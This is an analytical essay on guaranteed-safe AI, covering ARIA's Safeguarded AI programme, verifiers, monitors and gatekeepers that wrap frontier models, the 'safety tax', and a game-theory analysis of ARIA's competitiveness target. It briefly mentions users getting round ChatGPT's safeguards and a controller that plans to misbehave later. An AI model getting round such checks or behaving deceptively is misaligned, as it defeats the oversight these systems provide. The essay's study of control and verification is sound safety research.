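# Can AI with Proven Safety Limits Compete with General-Purpose Frontier Models on Usefulness, Speed and Investment?

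## What guaranteed-safe AI is and what it has to compete on

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which developers give a quantitative guarantee about an AI system's behaviour, such as a proved upper limit on the probability that it causes a certain kind of harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defined the family. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers who have warned about the technology's dangers. The paper takes its standard from aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, whose makers must meet exceptionally strict safety certification requirements.

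Frontier models, the leading general-purpose systems such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, come with no such guarantee. Their developers test them before release with sets of questions ("evals") and with red-teaming, in which skilled users try to provoke dangerous behaviour. These tests find real faults, but passing them is only weak evidence that a model will behave safely on prompts nobody tried. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI examined ChatGPT for months before release, yet users got round its precautions within a day.

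A guarantee would cover the untried cases as well. It also costs money and takes time, and a buyer who does not want to spend either can choose an unconstrained frontier model, whose safeguards, such as training, filters and monitoring, have not been proved to work. The guaranteed alternative is a bounded system, which may act only within limits that somebody has proved or checked for a stated task. How well it can compete depends a good deal on what the guarantee includes, because each part adds its own expense and time.

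### World model, specification, verifier

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), lists balancing a power grid among the early uses to explore. The controller of a grid orders generators and batteries up or down so that supply matches demand from moment to moment. Balancing Britain's grid cost £7 billion over 2022/3, according to ARIA (2024).

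The guarantee starts from a world model, a mathematical description of the environment in which the system acts. For the grid, it describes how lines, generators and batteries respond to each order, and what demand and weather may do meanwhile. The model is a function that takes the present state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next. It needs more than one distribution because engineers can estimate the odds of a generator failing, but not the odds of how millions of households will behave under a tariff nobody has tried. The model therefore has to cover a range of possible behaviours, and the controller has to pass the safety check under every one of them. Dalrymple and colleagues let a system mix strong and weak models in this way, for example with near-certainty about its sensors and much looser claims about people.

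The specification states precisely what the system must or must not do. For the grid, it might require at least a 99.999 per cent probability that the frequency stays inside a safe band for the next hour. Dalrymple's more general template requires that the probability of the controller harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing stay below one in 10,000. But an unbalanced grid soon fails, so if "doing nothing" means leaving the grid alone, a controller that blacks out a hospital may still meet the specification, because the hospital would have lost power anyway. The sensible baseline is what the present operators would have done. A person has to catch this kind of mistake in the specification, because a proof checker can't.

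The verifier then checks whether the controller meets the specification in the world model. Formally, the specification ψ assigns each pair of a policy π (the rule by which the controller turns observations into actions) and a world model *m* a value between 0 and 1. The verifier *V* computes or bounds that value, and the system qualifies if *V*(π, *m*) lies in a permissible range. If the verifier can show only that the grid controller keeps the frequency in band with a probability between 90 and 100 per cent, the controller fails any requirement above 90 per cent, even if its true reliability is much higher. A weak verifier can therefore keep a reliable controller out of use, as well as giving less assurance.

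Verifiers differ widely in strength. Dalrymple and colleagues rank them from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing near the bottom and automated searches for failures in the middle. They count only the top three levels as strong guarantees:

- at level 8, a finite run of tests comes with a known limit on how much it has left uncovered;
- at level 9, the verifier establishes a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero;
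- at level 10, the proof is also short enough for people to read and check.

They consider Level 9 enough for a formal proof because a proof can serve as a certificate. Even if the proof is very hard to find, a few hundred lines of code can check it.

That asymmetry matters for a grid controller that contains a neural network. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 revision of ARIA's programme thesis, Ammann concedes that an ordinary closed-form proof that such a controller keeps the grid stable may not be possible. She proposes instead training a second mathematical object whose existence implies stability. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity a little like energy. If it falls along every path the system can take, the system settles down. Finding such a function is hard, but an AI can do it without being trusted because a small checker confirms the result.

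### What the guarantee covers and what it leaves to assumptions

The guarantee holds for every situation in the world model, including those no tester would think of, whatever the cause of a potential failure. A controller that behaved well in tests but planned to misbehave later would fail verification, just as a clumsy one would. The guarantee does not cover situations outside the model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that formal verification (proof by machine-checked mathematics) gives complete certainty "given specified assumptions", but that nobody can yet use such techniques to give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

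A safety proof can depend on its assumptions more than it first appears. Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound: if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts every five seconds takes 17,280 steps a day. With ε at one in a million, the bound is 98.3 per cent for a day, about 60 per cent for thirty days and under 1 per cent for a year. The actual probabilities should be higher, since most errors in a model will do no harm. Still, a proof about a grid controller would provide little assurance over a year unless something caught the model's errors along the way.

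So the proposals add a monitor, which compares incoming data with the model's predictions, and a simple backup controller, which takes over when the data and predictions diverge. Dalrymple describes a version in which the verifier certifies, before each action, that the backup could still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If that check fails or runs out of time, the backup takes control, and the check at the previous step has already shown that it can recover. The safety of the whole system can then be proved by induction, one step at a time.

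Monitors cannot remove every assumption. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that were only assumed in the proofs. The specification, the assumptions, the proof checker and the hardware make up the trusted base, the parts that must be correct for a proof's guarantee to hold. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as AI does more of the proving, so people will have to audit these most carefully.

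An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model adequately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least writes them down. That reasoning is fair, but it doesn't show that an adequate model is affordable. It also overlooks an advantage of ordinary testing, which is that a trial on the real system includes facts nobody knew to write down. They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate models are possible. That may be true, but engineers may not be able to read a model that works inside a neural network. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, a position paper from February 2026, still treats formally analyzable learned world models as a vision, though one with some supporting results. The objection is much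 weaker for a grid, where the physics is old and well measured, than for, say, a household robot.

### The Open Agency Architecture

ARIA's programme grew out of a plan far more ambitious than a grid controller. In December 2022 Dalrymple, posting as davidad, asked in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* how to build an AI system that could help end the "acute risk period" without causing a catastrophe itself. That period is the years in which somebody could build a catastrophically dangerous AI and the world has no dependable defence. His architecture separated three jobs: modelling the world and eliciting what people want from it, planning against that model, and acting in real time. A formally verified checker would have to approve the plan before anyone carried it out. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, thought the world model alone would rank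 among the most ambitious scientific projects in history, though Dalrymple expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Their first criticism, about competition, was that major laboratories would have to agree to stop building larger models for at least a year, possibly longer.

### Usefulness, speed and investment

In a later ARIA thesis, Dalrymple says that safety does not matter unless the system is "an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives". A system can fall short of that in three ways.

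Usefulness is the range of tasks a system can do and how well it does them. A verified grid controller cannot draft a letter or write a computer program, so its range is narrower than any frontier model's. But it might do its one task better, and a grid operator may not need the others.

Speed covers both development and operation. A certified controller that takes four years to build may be several generations behind its rival by the time it is finished. A controller that needs ten seconds to check an order is useless on a grid that needs an order every five seconds. A product that is slow to develop may still run very fast.

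Investment means money and skilled people, and it affects both usefulness and speed. Investors fund what looks useful, and their money pays for better and faster development. ARIA has backed its programme with £59 million, which is a lot for research on mathematical guarantees but little compared with what frontier developers spend.

AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* makes a similar distinction between performance, cost and date. It rates value learning, which means training advanced AI systems to have human values, as very competitive on performance, fairly competitive on cost and poor on date, because it would take longer to get right. It adds that being late would matter less if the world changed gradually. By the same reasoning, a fixed delay puts guaranteed-safe AI at a greater disadvantage as the rest of the field speeds up.

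### The safety tax and its four sources

The safety tax, which many writers call the alignment tax, is the total competitive disadvantage of a safer system against the best less safe alternative. *pop culture alignment research and taxes* traces the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and credits fellow alignment researcher Paul Christiano with popularising it. According to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Christiano's two responses are either to persuade people to accept the disadvantage or to make it smaller. But Turan, Collins and colleagues warned in a 2023 roadmap for a prototype of the Open Agency Architecture that, without a common commitment, some laboratories might find the tax too heavy and take a riskier path.

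Verification overhead is narrower than the alignment tax. It covers only the extra money, time, running costs or lost performance that the guarantee itself requires. The two can change independently. If the grid controller's overhead stays the same while unconstrained models get better and cheaper, the tax rises. But if a grid operator refuses to hand control to any system without a guarantee, the tax may be zero or even negative despite a large overhead, because the controller couldn't be sold without the guarantee. *The case for a negative alignment tax* defends the general possibility that safety work might leave a system better off.

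Overhead comes from four places, and the grid controller would pay in all of them.

The modelling, specification and proof are one-off work. Engineers have to describe the network, the public and its regulators have to decide what risk of a blackout is acceptable, and a person or an AI has to find the certificate. Ammann observes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system, even for systems that held up well under attack, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel.

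The running costs come from checks during operation, the monitor, a backup that must always be ready, and cautious fallbacks. A backup controller is designed only to be verifiably safe, so the grid probably costs more to run while the backup is in control.

Even when a guaranteed-safe system works as intended, a performance gap remains. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to err on the side of caution by including more problems than will actually occur. A verifier using such a model will reject some safe actions, no doubt including some of the most profitable.

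Upkeep means repeating part of the work after each change. When households install solar panels, a power station closes, or the developer retrains the controller, the old proof covers only the previous version of the grid or controller. Ammann wants tools that recheck only what a change affects. These would help a great deal, but for now they are a design goal.

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the alignment tax differently, into lost performance, development expense and time to deployment. Separating delay from expense is useful because a rich company can absorb extra expense more easily than a late launch. But the categories cover only the period up to a model's release, and much of the tax on a controller that runs for twenty years may come later.

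Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the safety tax should shrink over time. They say a thorough set of evaluations costs roughly the same for each new system, whereas specifications and verification methods can be reused across many systems. This is most convincing for specifications, because a requirement such as "keep the frequency in band" need not change when a power grid's controller does. It is less convincing for the world model, which must be updated as the grid changes, and each new controller still needs its own certificate. Reuse therefore saves the most where the software changes often and the environment changes slowly.

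### Replacing a frontier model or wrapping it

A bounded system can operate without a frontier model, or it can run one inside a set of checks. Dalrymple and colleagues allow both, because their definition doesn't specify how developers produce the core AI.

A replacement system does the job alone. One proposal is to swap the neural network for conventional software, which an AI writes or researchers distil from a trained network, and then verify the software. A grid controller of this sort could be small, fast and cheap to run. But it competes against frontier models and doesn't directly benefit when they improve, so its developers have to raise their own money and make their own progress.

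In a wrapper, the frontier model proposes actions and a gatekeeper lets through only those shown to meet the specification. The wrapped model competes with the same model without the wrapper, so its safety tax is the cost of the checks plus the value lost when the gatekeeper refuses or delays an action. There is no separate gap in intelligence to close. When a better frontier model appears, the operator can swap it in, and the companies that build such models have already paid for most of the research. The new model may balance a power grid better, but it still cannot act on anything the world model leaves out, and the more unusual its proposals, the more of them the gatekeeper is likely to reject or fail to check in time.

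The main workflow in Dalrymple's 2024 thesis falls between the two. Frontier models help experts write the world model and search for proofs, while another copy is trained further, and perhaps compressed, into a network that the verifier can handle. Only that proven network is deployed on the grid. It is a replacement in operation, with a fixed level of ability and no large model to consult, but its development depends on frontier models, because every improvement in general-purpose models makes the next controller cheaper to specify, train and prove.

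## The argument that constrained systems lose, and the replies to it

The general argument against bounded systems is older than ChatGPT. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work as a tool, like Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, Gwern Branwen predicted that tools would lose to agents because agents act faster, without waiting for a person, and learn better.

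A bounded system is not necessarily a tool in this sense. The verified grid controller, for example, acts without human approval. Gwern's argument therefore applies to bounded systems only to the extent that machine-checked limits have the same drawbacks as human approval.

### Speed of action

The argument about speed rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction *f* of a process can't be shortened, speeding up the rest can make the whole at most 1/*f* times faster. Gwern applies this to high-frequency trading, in which firms buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay, even a perfect algorithm can only double the speed. Trading firms therefore keep people out of the loop, and when the software misbehaves, staff may not understand the problem before the losses mount. He thinks this makes the Knight Capital trading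 disaster unsurprising.

People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked among the machine's suggestions. Gwern writes that by about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick.

A proof checker is much faster than a person, but Amdahl's law applies to it too. If a frontier model takes nine seconds to choose an action and a gatekeeper takes one second to check it, the check makes the system 11 per cent slower. If the next model needs only 0.9 seconds and the check still takes one, the system takes more than twice as long as the model alone. So the gatekeeper has to get faster along with the models.

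How much that matters depends on whether the task rewards the fastest response or only requires one by a deadline. A trader who is a millisecond late may lose the deal, but a grid that needs an order every five seconds gains little from getting it in one second. A controller that engineers verify completely before deployment needs no proof search while it runs.

### Learning by acting

Gwern gives more weight to learning. An AI that chooses its own data can learn from far less of it. For example, an engineer might want to find the load at which a component starts to fail. With loads picked at random, finding it to within an error ε takes on the order of 1/ε tests. Always testing the middle of the remaining range takes about log₂(1/ε). For an accuracy of one part in a thousand, that means ten tests instead of roughly a thousand. His best-known case is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which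 reached professional strength by predicting the moves in human games and became superhuman only by playing against itself and exploring positions that no human game contained.

He adds what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose not to act, so with enough data it should do at least as well as any tool. The same reasoning works for verified limits. If Π is the set of all policies, Π_safe the subset that a verifier accepts, and *U* the value of a policy to its user, then

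max *U* over Π ≥ max *U* over Π_safe.

This inequality is true, but it doesn't prove that constrained systems lose. Its two sides are equal whenever the verifier accepts the best policy in Π. More importantly, nobody can buy that best policy. Customers can only buy the policy that training found, and they have to judge from tests whether it will ruin them. A guarantee is worth most to customers who can't make that judgment.

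The learning advantage also comes mostly from training. AlphaGo explored in simulated games, where a bad move harmed nobody, and its developers could have frozen it afterwards. The grid controller can likewise try unsafe actions in simulation and be verified before it is used. It cannot learn on the job, however, because each change to the controller needs a new certificate. It also cannot learn anything that the simulator's builders left out. I expect these limits to matter little on a power grid but a great deal in a market where rivals adapt every day.

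Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the same pressure, with laboratories making their AIs agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. This is good evidence that customers want AI to act, but not that they object to limits on what it may do.

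### One agent or many services

Limits also narrow the range of tasks a system can do. Gwern quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thought it infeasible to write special-purpose software for every task in a modern economy, because it would take too long and some of the tasks would change before the work was done.

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way round this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He starts from the fact that developing AI is itself a collection of tasks, which AI can increasingly do. If one service can develop new services on request, the services together become as general as any single agent, although none of them needs open-ended goals. He calls the result Comprehensive AI Services. In the slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, "comprehensive" plays the same role as "general" in artificial general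 intelligence (AGI).

A service in Drexler's sense does something people want "in bounded time with bounded resources", as he put it in a 2018 talk at EA Global. A translation system, for example, may know a great deal about the world and still only translate. Drexler concludes that unified AGI agents "offer no compelling value", and that competition gives firms little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. In design and planning, he even counts human oversight as a source of value. This is plausible for a bridge, since the client has to choose a design anyway, but much less plausible for high-frequency trading.

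AI development since 2019 has only partly matched Drexler's model. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he thought the abstract model fitted reality "quite well", but admitted that large language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, published after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, he observes that systems with many components have become dominant and that "agentic" workflows organise task-focused work. Gwern could cite the same products as evidence that agents have displaced tools. Their commercial success therefore doesn't show which of them is right, though it is evidence against the view that people will settle for AI that only advises.

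The harder problem for guaranteed-safe AI is the work needed to add each new task. A user can give a general model a new task by describing it, but a proved service needs a new specification and often a new world model. Drexler's services avoid this work because they don't depend on proof. He writes in a section heading that strong task focus "does not require formal task specification". If he is right, bounded services may do very well while proofs remain rare, and guaranteed-safe AI would have to compete with cheap, unproved services as well as with agents.

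In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes formally verified tools and software but calls it "uncompetitive" to build them instead of generally capable AI. This is a serious objection to systems that replace a general model, but it is weaker against a wrapper, which keeps the model.

### What a proof can cover

A bounded system that kept up with its rivals would still be a poor purchase if its guarantee left out the important dangers. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the guarantee would leave them out, because proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world.

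Dickson's best example is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal verification tool called PropCheck to establish that bugs in the onboard software would not make the landing fail. The guarantee did not cover the parachute, the terrain or a defective transistor. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites puts software at about 20 per cent of the total risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 per cent to about 40. That reduction is well worth having on such an expensive mission, but it falls far short of guaranteeing a landing.

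Dickson also argues that if such proofs were remotely practical, the market would already have produced several well-known examples. A proof that a drone could not crash would be worth a great deal of money, regardless of any worry about advanced AI, yet he says no examples come to mind. This is decent evidence that such proofs have not been practical so far. But they could be missing because they are impossible or because they take too many hours of expert labour, and making proofs easier to write would help only in the second case.

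He makes a good case that labour is not the only obstacle for some threats. He argues that a verifier would have to simulate a new virus in a human body over years to learn whether it would harm people. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one "minimal" cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The measurements needed for such a simulation are also missing. A multi-year Google project mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

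A reader of Dickson's post objected that nobody needs such a simulation, because the proposal was for DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. Checking an order against a list is a far smaller job. However, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), the paper Dickson was criticising, also describes biochemical design AI that refuses any design not "provably safe for humans". Dickson is right that this broader guarantee would need the simulation. The narrower guarantee seems achievable, but it would miss a pathogen newly invented by an AI.

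Another commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argued more usefully that programmers can prove software never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, but not that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. For the second proof, they would first have to describe every system the software might touch. On this view, guarantees are most practical where the possible harm stays inside a system that engineers have already modelled, as much of it does on a grid. They are less practical for a chatbot, because its answers can do harm anywhere people use them.

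Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, replied in the same discussion that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, since they can design new ones to be verifiable. This is also a fair answer to much of the theoretical pessimism. For example, Young reports in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025) that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete. No known method solves every case of such a problem quickly, but designers can look for the easy cases.

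Omohundro also expected AI to make verification easy, and relayed a forecast that AI would prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. Dickson's main point is that finding the proof was never the hardest part of his examples, and this holds even if Omohundro is right. Dickson also doubts that AGI would help enough with modelling and measurement, since experts have already spent millions of hours on them. I find this less convincing, because several orders of magnitude more expert labour might achieve a good deal, although experiments on living things would still take time.

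Dickson's last worry is that a buyer must make sure the installed machine matches the one in the proof, with no defects or hidden back doors. He thinks this requires intensive, continuous physical inspection, which would add to the machine's running costs.

### Law and reliability as ways to win customers

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro propose an approach that does not depend on customers preferring guaranteed systems. It builds on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a proof of compliance that the recipient can check. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, AI would rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs, and people would keep control of the specifications. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a demonstration in which an automated tool extracted the algorithm from a network trained to add numbers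 and wrote it in Python. The researchers then proved that the program adds *any* numbers correctly. Tegmark called this a toy example, and the program is far simpler than a chatbot.

To keep proven systems competitive, the plan would legally require all sufficiently powerful hardware to run only code that is proved to comply with safety standards. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this with the US Food and Drug Administration, whose existence gives companies a reason to invest heavily in clinical trials. Such a law would remove cheaper, unproved rivals from the market, and with them most of the safety tax. But it would have to apply worldwide, or developers could move to chips made elsewhere. The drug comparison shows that an industry can survive expensive safety requirements, but not that it could survive a requirement for proof. Clinical trials supply statistical evidence, which is much easier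 to obtain for a complicated system than a proof.

ARIA hoped to win customers without compulsion. Dalrymple organised the programme's first thesis around three objections and planned a demonstration against each:

- **Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world.** ARIA would build a tool with which experts on, say, grids or epidemics could write models and specifications without being mathematicians.
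- **Training a system that provably meets a specification would not be economically competitive.** Researchers would train a controller, in simulation, that had proved safety bounds and beat uncertified ones on both performance and resilience.
- **Nobody would use a provable system, because the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead.** An organisation would put one into real production and keep it running.

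His answer to the last objection is that unreliability already keeps AI out of valuable work. Frontier models can serve entertainment, media, advertising and sales, where mistakes are tolerable, but a gatekeeper could open up business-critical and safety-critical uses. The first demonstration was to be in a field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. (The thesis also contains a rough calculation of how competitive safe AI would have to be overall.)

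Dalrymple's criteria for choosing applications avoid most of Dickson's objections. The criteria are that scientists already understand the field, its behaviour is predictable in principle, and unreliability is holding back the adoption of AI. Success in such fields would be little evidence that the approach works for viruses or chatbots. It would also leave open whether buyers want proof or only a good record. If frontier models become reliable enough to satisfy grid operators after ordinary testing, the market for systems with proven limits will shrink.

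### Questions that past cases can answer

The disagreement is partly about future AI, but several of its premises concern how people have built and bought guaranteed systems before.

- Once the developers had finished the proof, did the product run more slowly or do less than its ordinary rivals? If the gap closed, the inequality between constrained and unconstrained policies mattered little in practice.
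- How long did it take to extend the guarantee to a new feature or a new version, and how far did competitors get in the meantime?
- What share of the failures that users actually suffered did the guarantee cover? Dickson's Mars figures suggest a minority, but the share could be much larger in software whose main danger is an attacker exploiting a bug.
- Who paid? Voluntary purchases would support ARIA's view of reliability, while a record of sales only under legal compulsion would favour Tegmark and Omohundro's route.
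- Did the guarantee open a market that remained closed to everyone else, or did unproved products get in later on the strength of testing and a good record?

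## ARIA's 2024 calculation of how competitive safe AI must be

In ARIA's first thesis, Dalrymple set a requirement that guaranteed-safe AI deliver more than 5 per cent of the value that unconstrained AI could create, over less than 15 years. The 5 per cent figure is based on a small game-theory exercise in the appendix, in which two players each choose between "safe" and "mainstream" AI.

The two players could be governments or companies; Dalrymple doesn't name them. A player who chooses safe design agrees that for *T* years it will use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. Those systems meanwhile help to build defences against rogue AI. Once the defences are good enough, the restriction ends and everyone can use AI at full power. The safe player gives up income for *T* years in return for a much lower risk of catastrophe.

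### The payoffs

The game measures every outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. A catastrophic accident is worth 0. Winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out to be aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intended, is worth 1. The other assumptions are these:

- Mainstream AI causes an accident with a probability of 50 per cent, and safe AI with a probability of 0.6 per cent.
- Two players who make the same choice have equal chances of winning. A safe player facing a mainstream one wins only 5 per cent of the time.
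- Losing to a mainstream rival whose AI is aligned is worth 0.1. Losing to a safe rival costs almost nothing, because Dalrymple expects the winner to share the benefits.

The value of safe design, α, depends on how long the restriction lasts and how much safe AI earns in the meantime:

α = γ^T + α0(1 − γ^T)

In the formula, α0 is the share of mainstream value that safe AI yields during the restriction. The discount factor γ makes a payment next year worth less than the same payment now. Dalrymple sets it at 1/1.0533, using the US federal funds rate at the time, 5.33 per cent. The weight of the restricted years is 1 − γ^T, and the weight of all later years is γ^T.

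His most hopeful case has a 10-year restriction and an α0 of 16.9 per cent. Since γ^10 is 0.595, α is 0.595 + 0.169 × 0.405, or about 66 per cent.

These assumptions give four expected payoffs. If both players choose safe design, each can expect slightly less than 0.66, because of the small risk of an accident. A player who chooses mainstream design against a safe rival wins 95 per cent of the time, but half of those wins end in an accident, which leaves 0.475. The races that player loses add about 0.03, for a total of 0.51. If both choose mainstream design, there is a 50 per cent chance of an accident and otherwise an even chance of 1 or 0.1, for an average of 0.28. A safe player facing a mainstream rival can expect only 0.08.

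| A player's own choice | If the other chooses safe | If the other chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

### Deadlock, Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* defines a Nash equilibrium as a choice of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. In the table, a player whose rival goes mainstream does better by going mainstream too, so both going mainstream is always an equilibrium. Whether both going safe is also an equilibrium depends on α.

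In a **Deadlock**, both players prefer racing each other to both choosing safety, so they have nothing to negotiate about. Under Dalrymple's assumptions, this happens when α is below 27.8 per cent.

When α is between 27.8 and 50.5 per cent, the game is a **Prisoner's Dilemma**. Both players would be better off if both chose safe design, but each does better still by going mainstream while the other stays safe. An agreement would help both but would collapse without enforcement.

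A **Stag Hunt** takes its name from two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. If one player chooses safe design, the other now does best by choosing it too (0.66 against 0.51 in the table), so two players who trust each other have no reason to cheat. If they don't trust each other, they may still end up racing. α must be above 50.5 per cent for the game to be a Stag Hunt.

Dalrymple marked three points on a chart of these regions. The first was his estimate of how people saw safe AI in 2024. The other two showed how people would see it, and how it would really be, if ARIA's programme succeeded.

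| Point on the chart | Restriction (*T*) | Interim value (α0) | Overall value (α) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current perception | 30 years | 3% | 23% | Deadlock |
| Perception after success | 13 years | 6% | 54% | Stag Hunt |
| Reality after success | 10 years | 16.9% | 66% | Stag Hunt |

The thesis gives α0 as 16.9 per cent in the text of the appendix, 16.6 per cent in the caption of another chart, and 20 per cent in a written description of the main chart. Even the highest figure would raise α to only 68 per cent, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the argument.

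The first two rows suggest that α0 matters little, since almost all of the improvement between them comes from the shorter restriction. If people believed α0 was 6 per cent but still expected to wait 30 years, α would be 26 per cent and the game would still be a Deadlock. If they expected to wait 13 years but still believed α0 was only 3 per cent, α would be 52 per cent, which is enough for a Stag Hunt.

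### What the 5 per cent target means

The target is part of what Dalrymple calls the programme's most aspirational theory of change. He hoped for a worldwide scientific consensus that AI systems with safety guarantees would be able to defend humanity against rogue AI in less than 15 years, and would deliver more than 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's potential value in the meantime. Players who believed this could then rationally agree to follow the safe path.

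The 5 per cent is a share of the profits from the whole economy's use of AI, not a measure of how well a verified system must do against a frontier model at any particular job. Safe AI could meet the target by matching mainstream AI in uses that make up 5 per cent of the value, even if it were absent from the rest. If unconstrained AI would earn £1 trillion a year, safe AI would need to earn £50 billion. Even a controller that saved the entire £7 billion cost of balancing Britain's grid would supply only about a seventh of that. ARIA's planned demonstration in a single field would therefore have been a small step towards the target even if it had fully succeeded.

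The calculation is rough, and its two limits don't quite fit the model. At 15 years and 5 per cent, α is 48.6 per cent, which is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. A 15-year restriction needs an α0 of 8.6 per cent, and an α0 of 5 per cent is enough only if the restriction lasts at most 14.2 years.

A more serious problem is that, for any restriction shorter than about 13.1 years, the formula gives a Stag Hunt even when α0 is zero, meaning that safe AI earns nothing in the meantime. The 5 per cent therefore changes the outcome only for restrictions of between 13.1 and 14.2 years, and it is too little for longer ones.

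This is because most of α comes from the years after the restriction. In the 10-year case, those years contribute 59.5 of its 66 percentage points, while everything safe AI earns during the ten years contributes fewer than seven. Dalrymple's calculation is therefore weak evidence that a small market share would be enough for safe AI to compete. It mostly shows that patient players will accept a long wait when the alternative is an even chance of catastrophe.

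### Less patient players

The federal funds rate is the interest rate American banks charge one another for overnight loans. Dalrymple chose it to reflect the time preference of large flows of capital, but it is low for this purpose because these loans carry very little risk. Investors in a new technology normally demand a much higher return.

At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the years after a 10-year restriction have a weight of only 39 per cent. The hopeful case then has an α of 49 per cent and becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. To restore the Stag Hunt, safe AI would have to earn 19.5 per cent of mainstream value during the restriction. The 13-year case would require 30 per cent, five times the share Dalrymple expected people to believe in after a successful programme. At a discount rate of 20 per cent, which is more typical of venture capital, even the 10-year restriction would require 41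 per cent.

Interim earnings matter a good deal to players like these. A government planning for future generations might use a discount rate of 1 per cent, and the ten years of low earnings would then matter very little.

### A lower risk of accidents

The result is even more sensitive to the 50 per cent chance of an accident with mainstream AI. Dalrymple calls this figure "minimally confident" and doesn't derive it from evidence about AI. He argues that when there are only two possible outcomes and nothing to favour either, 50 per cent is the estimate with the smallest worst-case error. The same reasoning would give safe AI a 50 per cent risk too, but he gives it 0.6 per cent, presumably because a proof would be evidence that an accident is unlikely.

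A simplified version of the game shows why the figure matters so much. Suppose that safe AI never has an accident and that a mainstream player always beats a safe one. If mainstream AI has an accident with probability *q*, deserting a safe partner is worth 1 − *q* and staying is worth α. A Stag Hunt therefore requires

α > 1 − *q*.

With *q* at 50 per cent, α must exceed 50 per cent, very close to the exact figure of 50.5 per cent. With *q* at 10 per cent, α must exceed 90 per cent, so a 10-year restriction requires an α0 of (0.9 − 0.595)/0.405, or about 75 per cent. The full model gives 78 per cent. Safe AI would have to be nearly as lucrative as mainstream AI from the start, or the restriction would have to end after little more than two years.

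A 10 per cent risk is not an unusually low estimate. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. Many people who fund and build AI presumably think the risk is lower.

Dalrymple tested this assumption in a chart that varies the accident risk and shows the game changing from Prisoner's Dilemma to Stag Hunt as the risk rises. But the chart makes his conclusion look more robust than it is, because he drew it with a discount rate of 1 per cent, which he describes as suited to the distant future. The game changes at an accident risk of about 9 per cent at that rate, but at about 34 per cent at the 5.33 per cent rate he uses everywhere else.

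The accident risk of safe AI matters much less. In the hopeful case, it could rise from 0.6 to about 24 per cent before the game stopped being a Stag Hunt. On these numbers, a fairly loose safety guarantee ready in ten years would do more for cooperation than a nearly perfect one that took twenty.

### Firms and governments

The formula behind all these calculations works strongly against safe AI because it assigns a value of 0 both to a year in which safe AI earns nothing and to a year after a catastrophe. This is a fair approximation for a company, since its shareholders lose everything if it goes bankrupt and can't lose more if its product destroys a city. But it makes little sense for a government, because a country that goes without advanced AI for ten years still exists.

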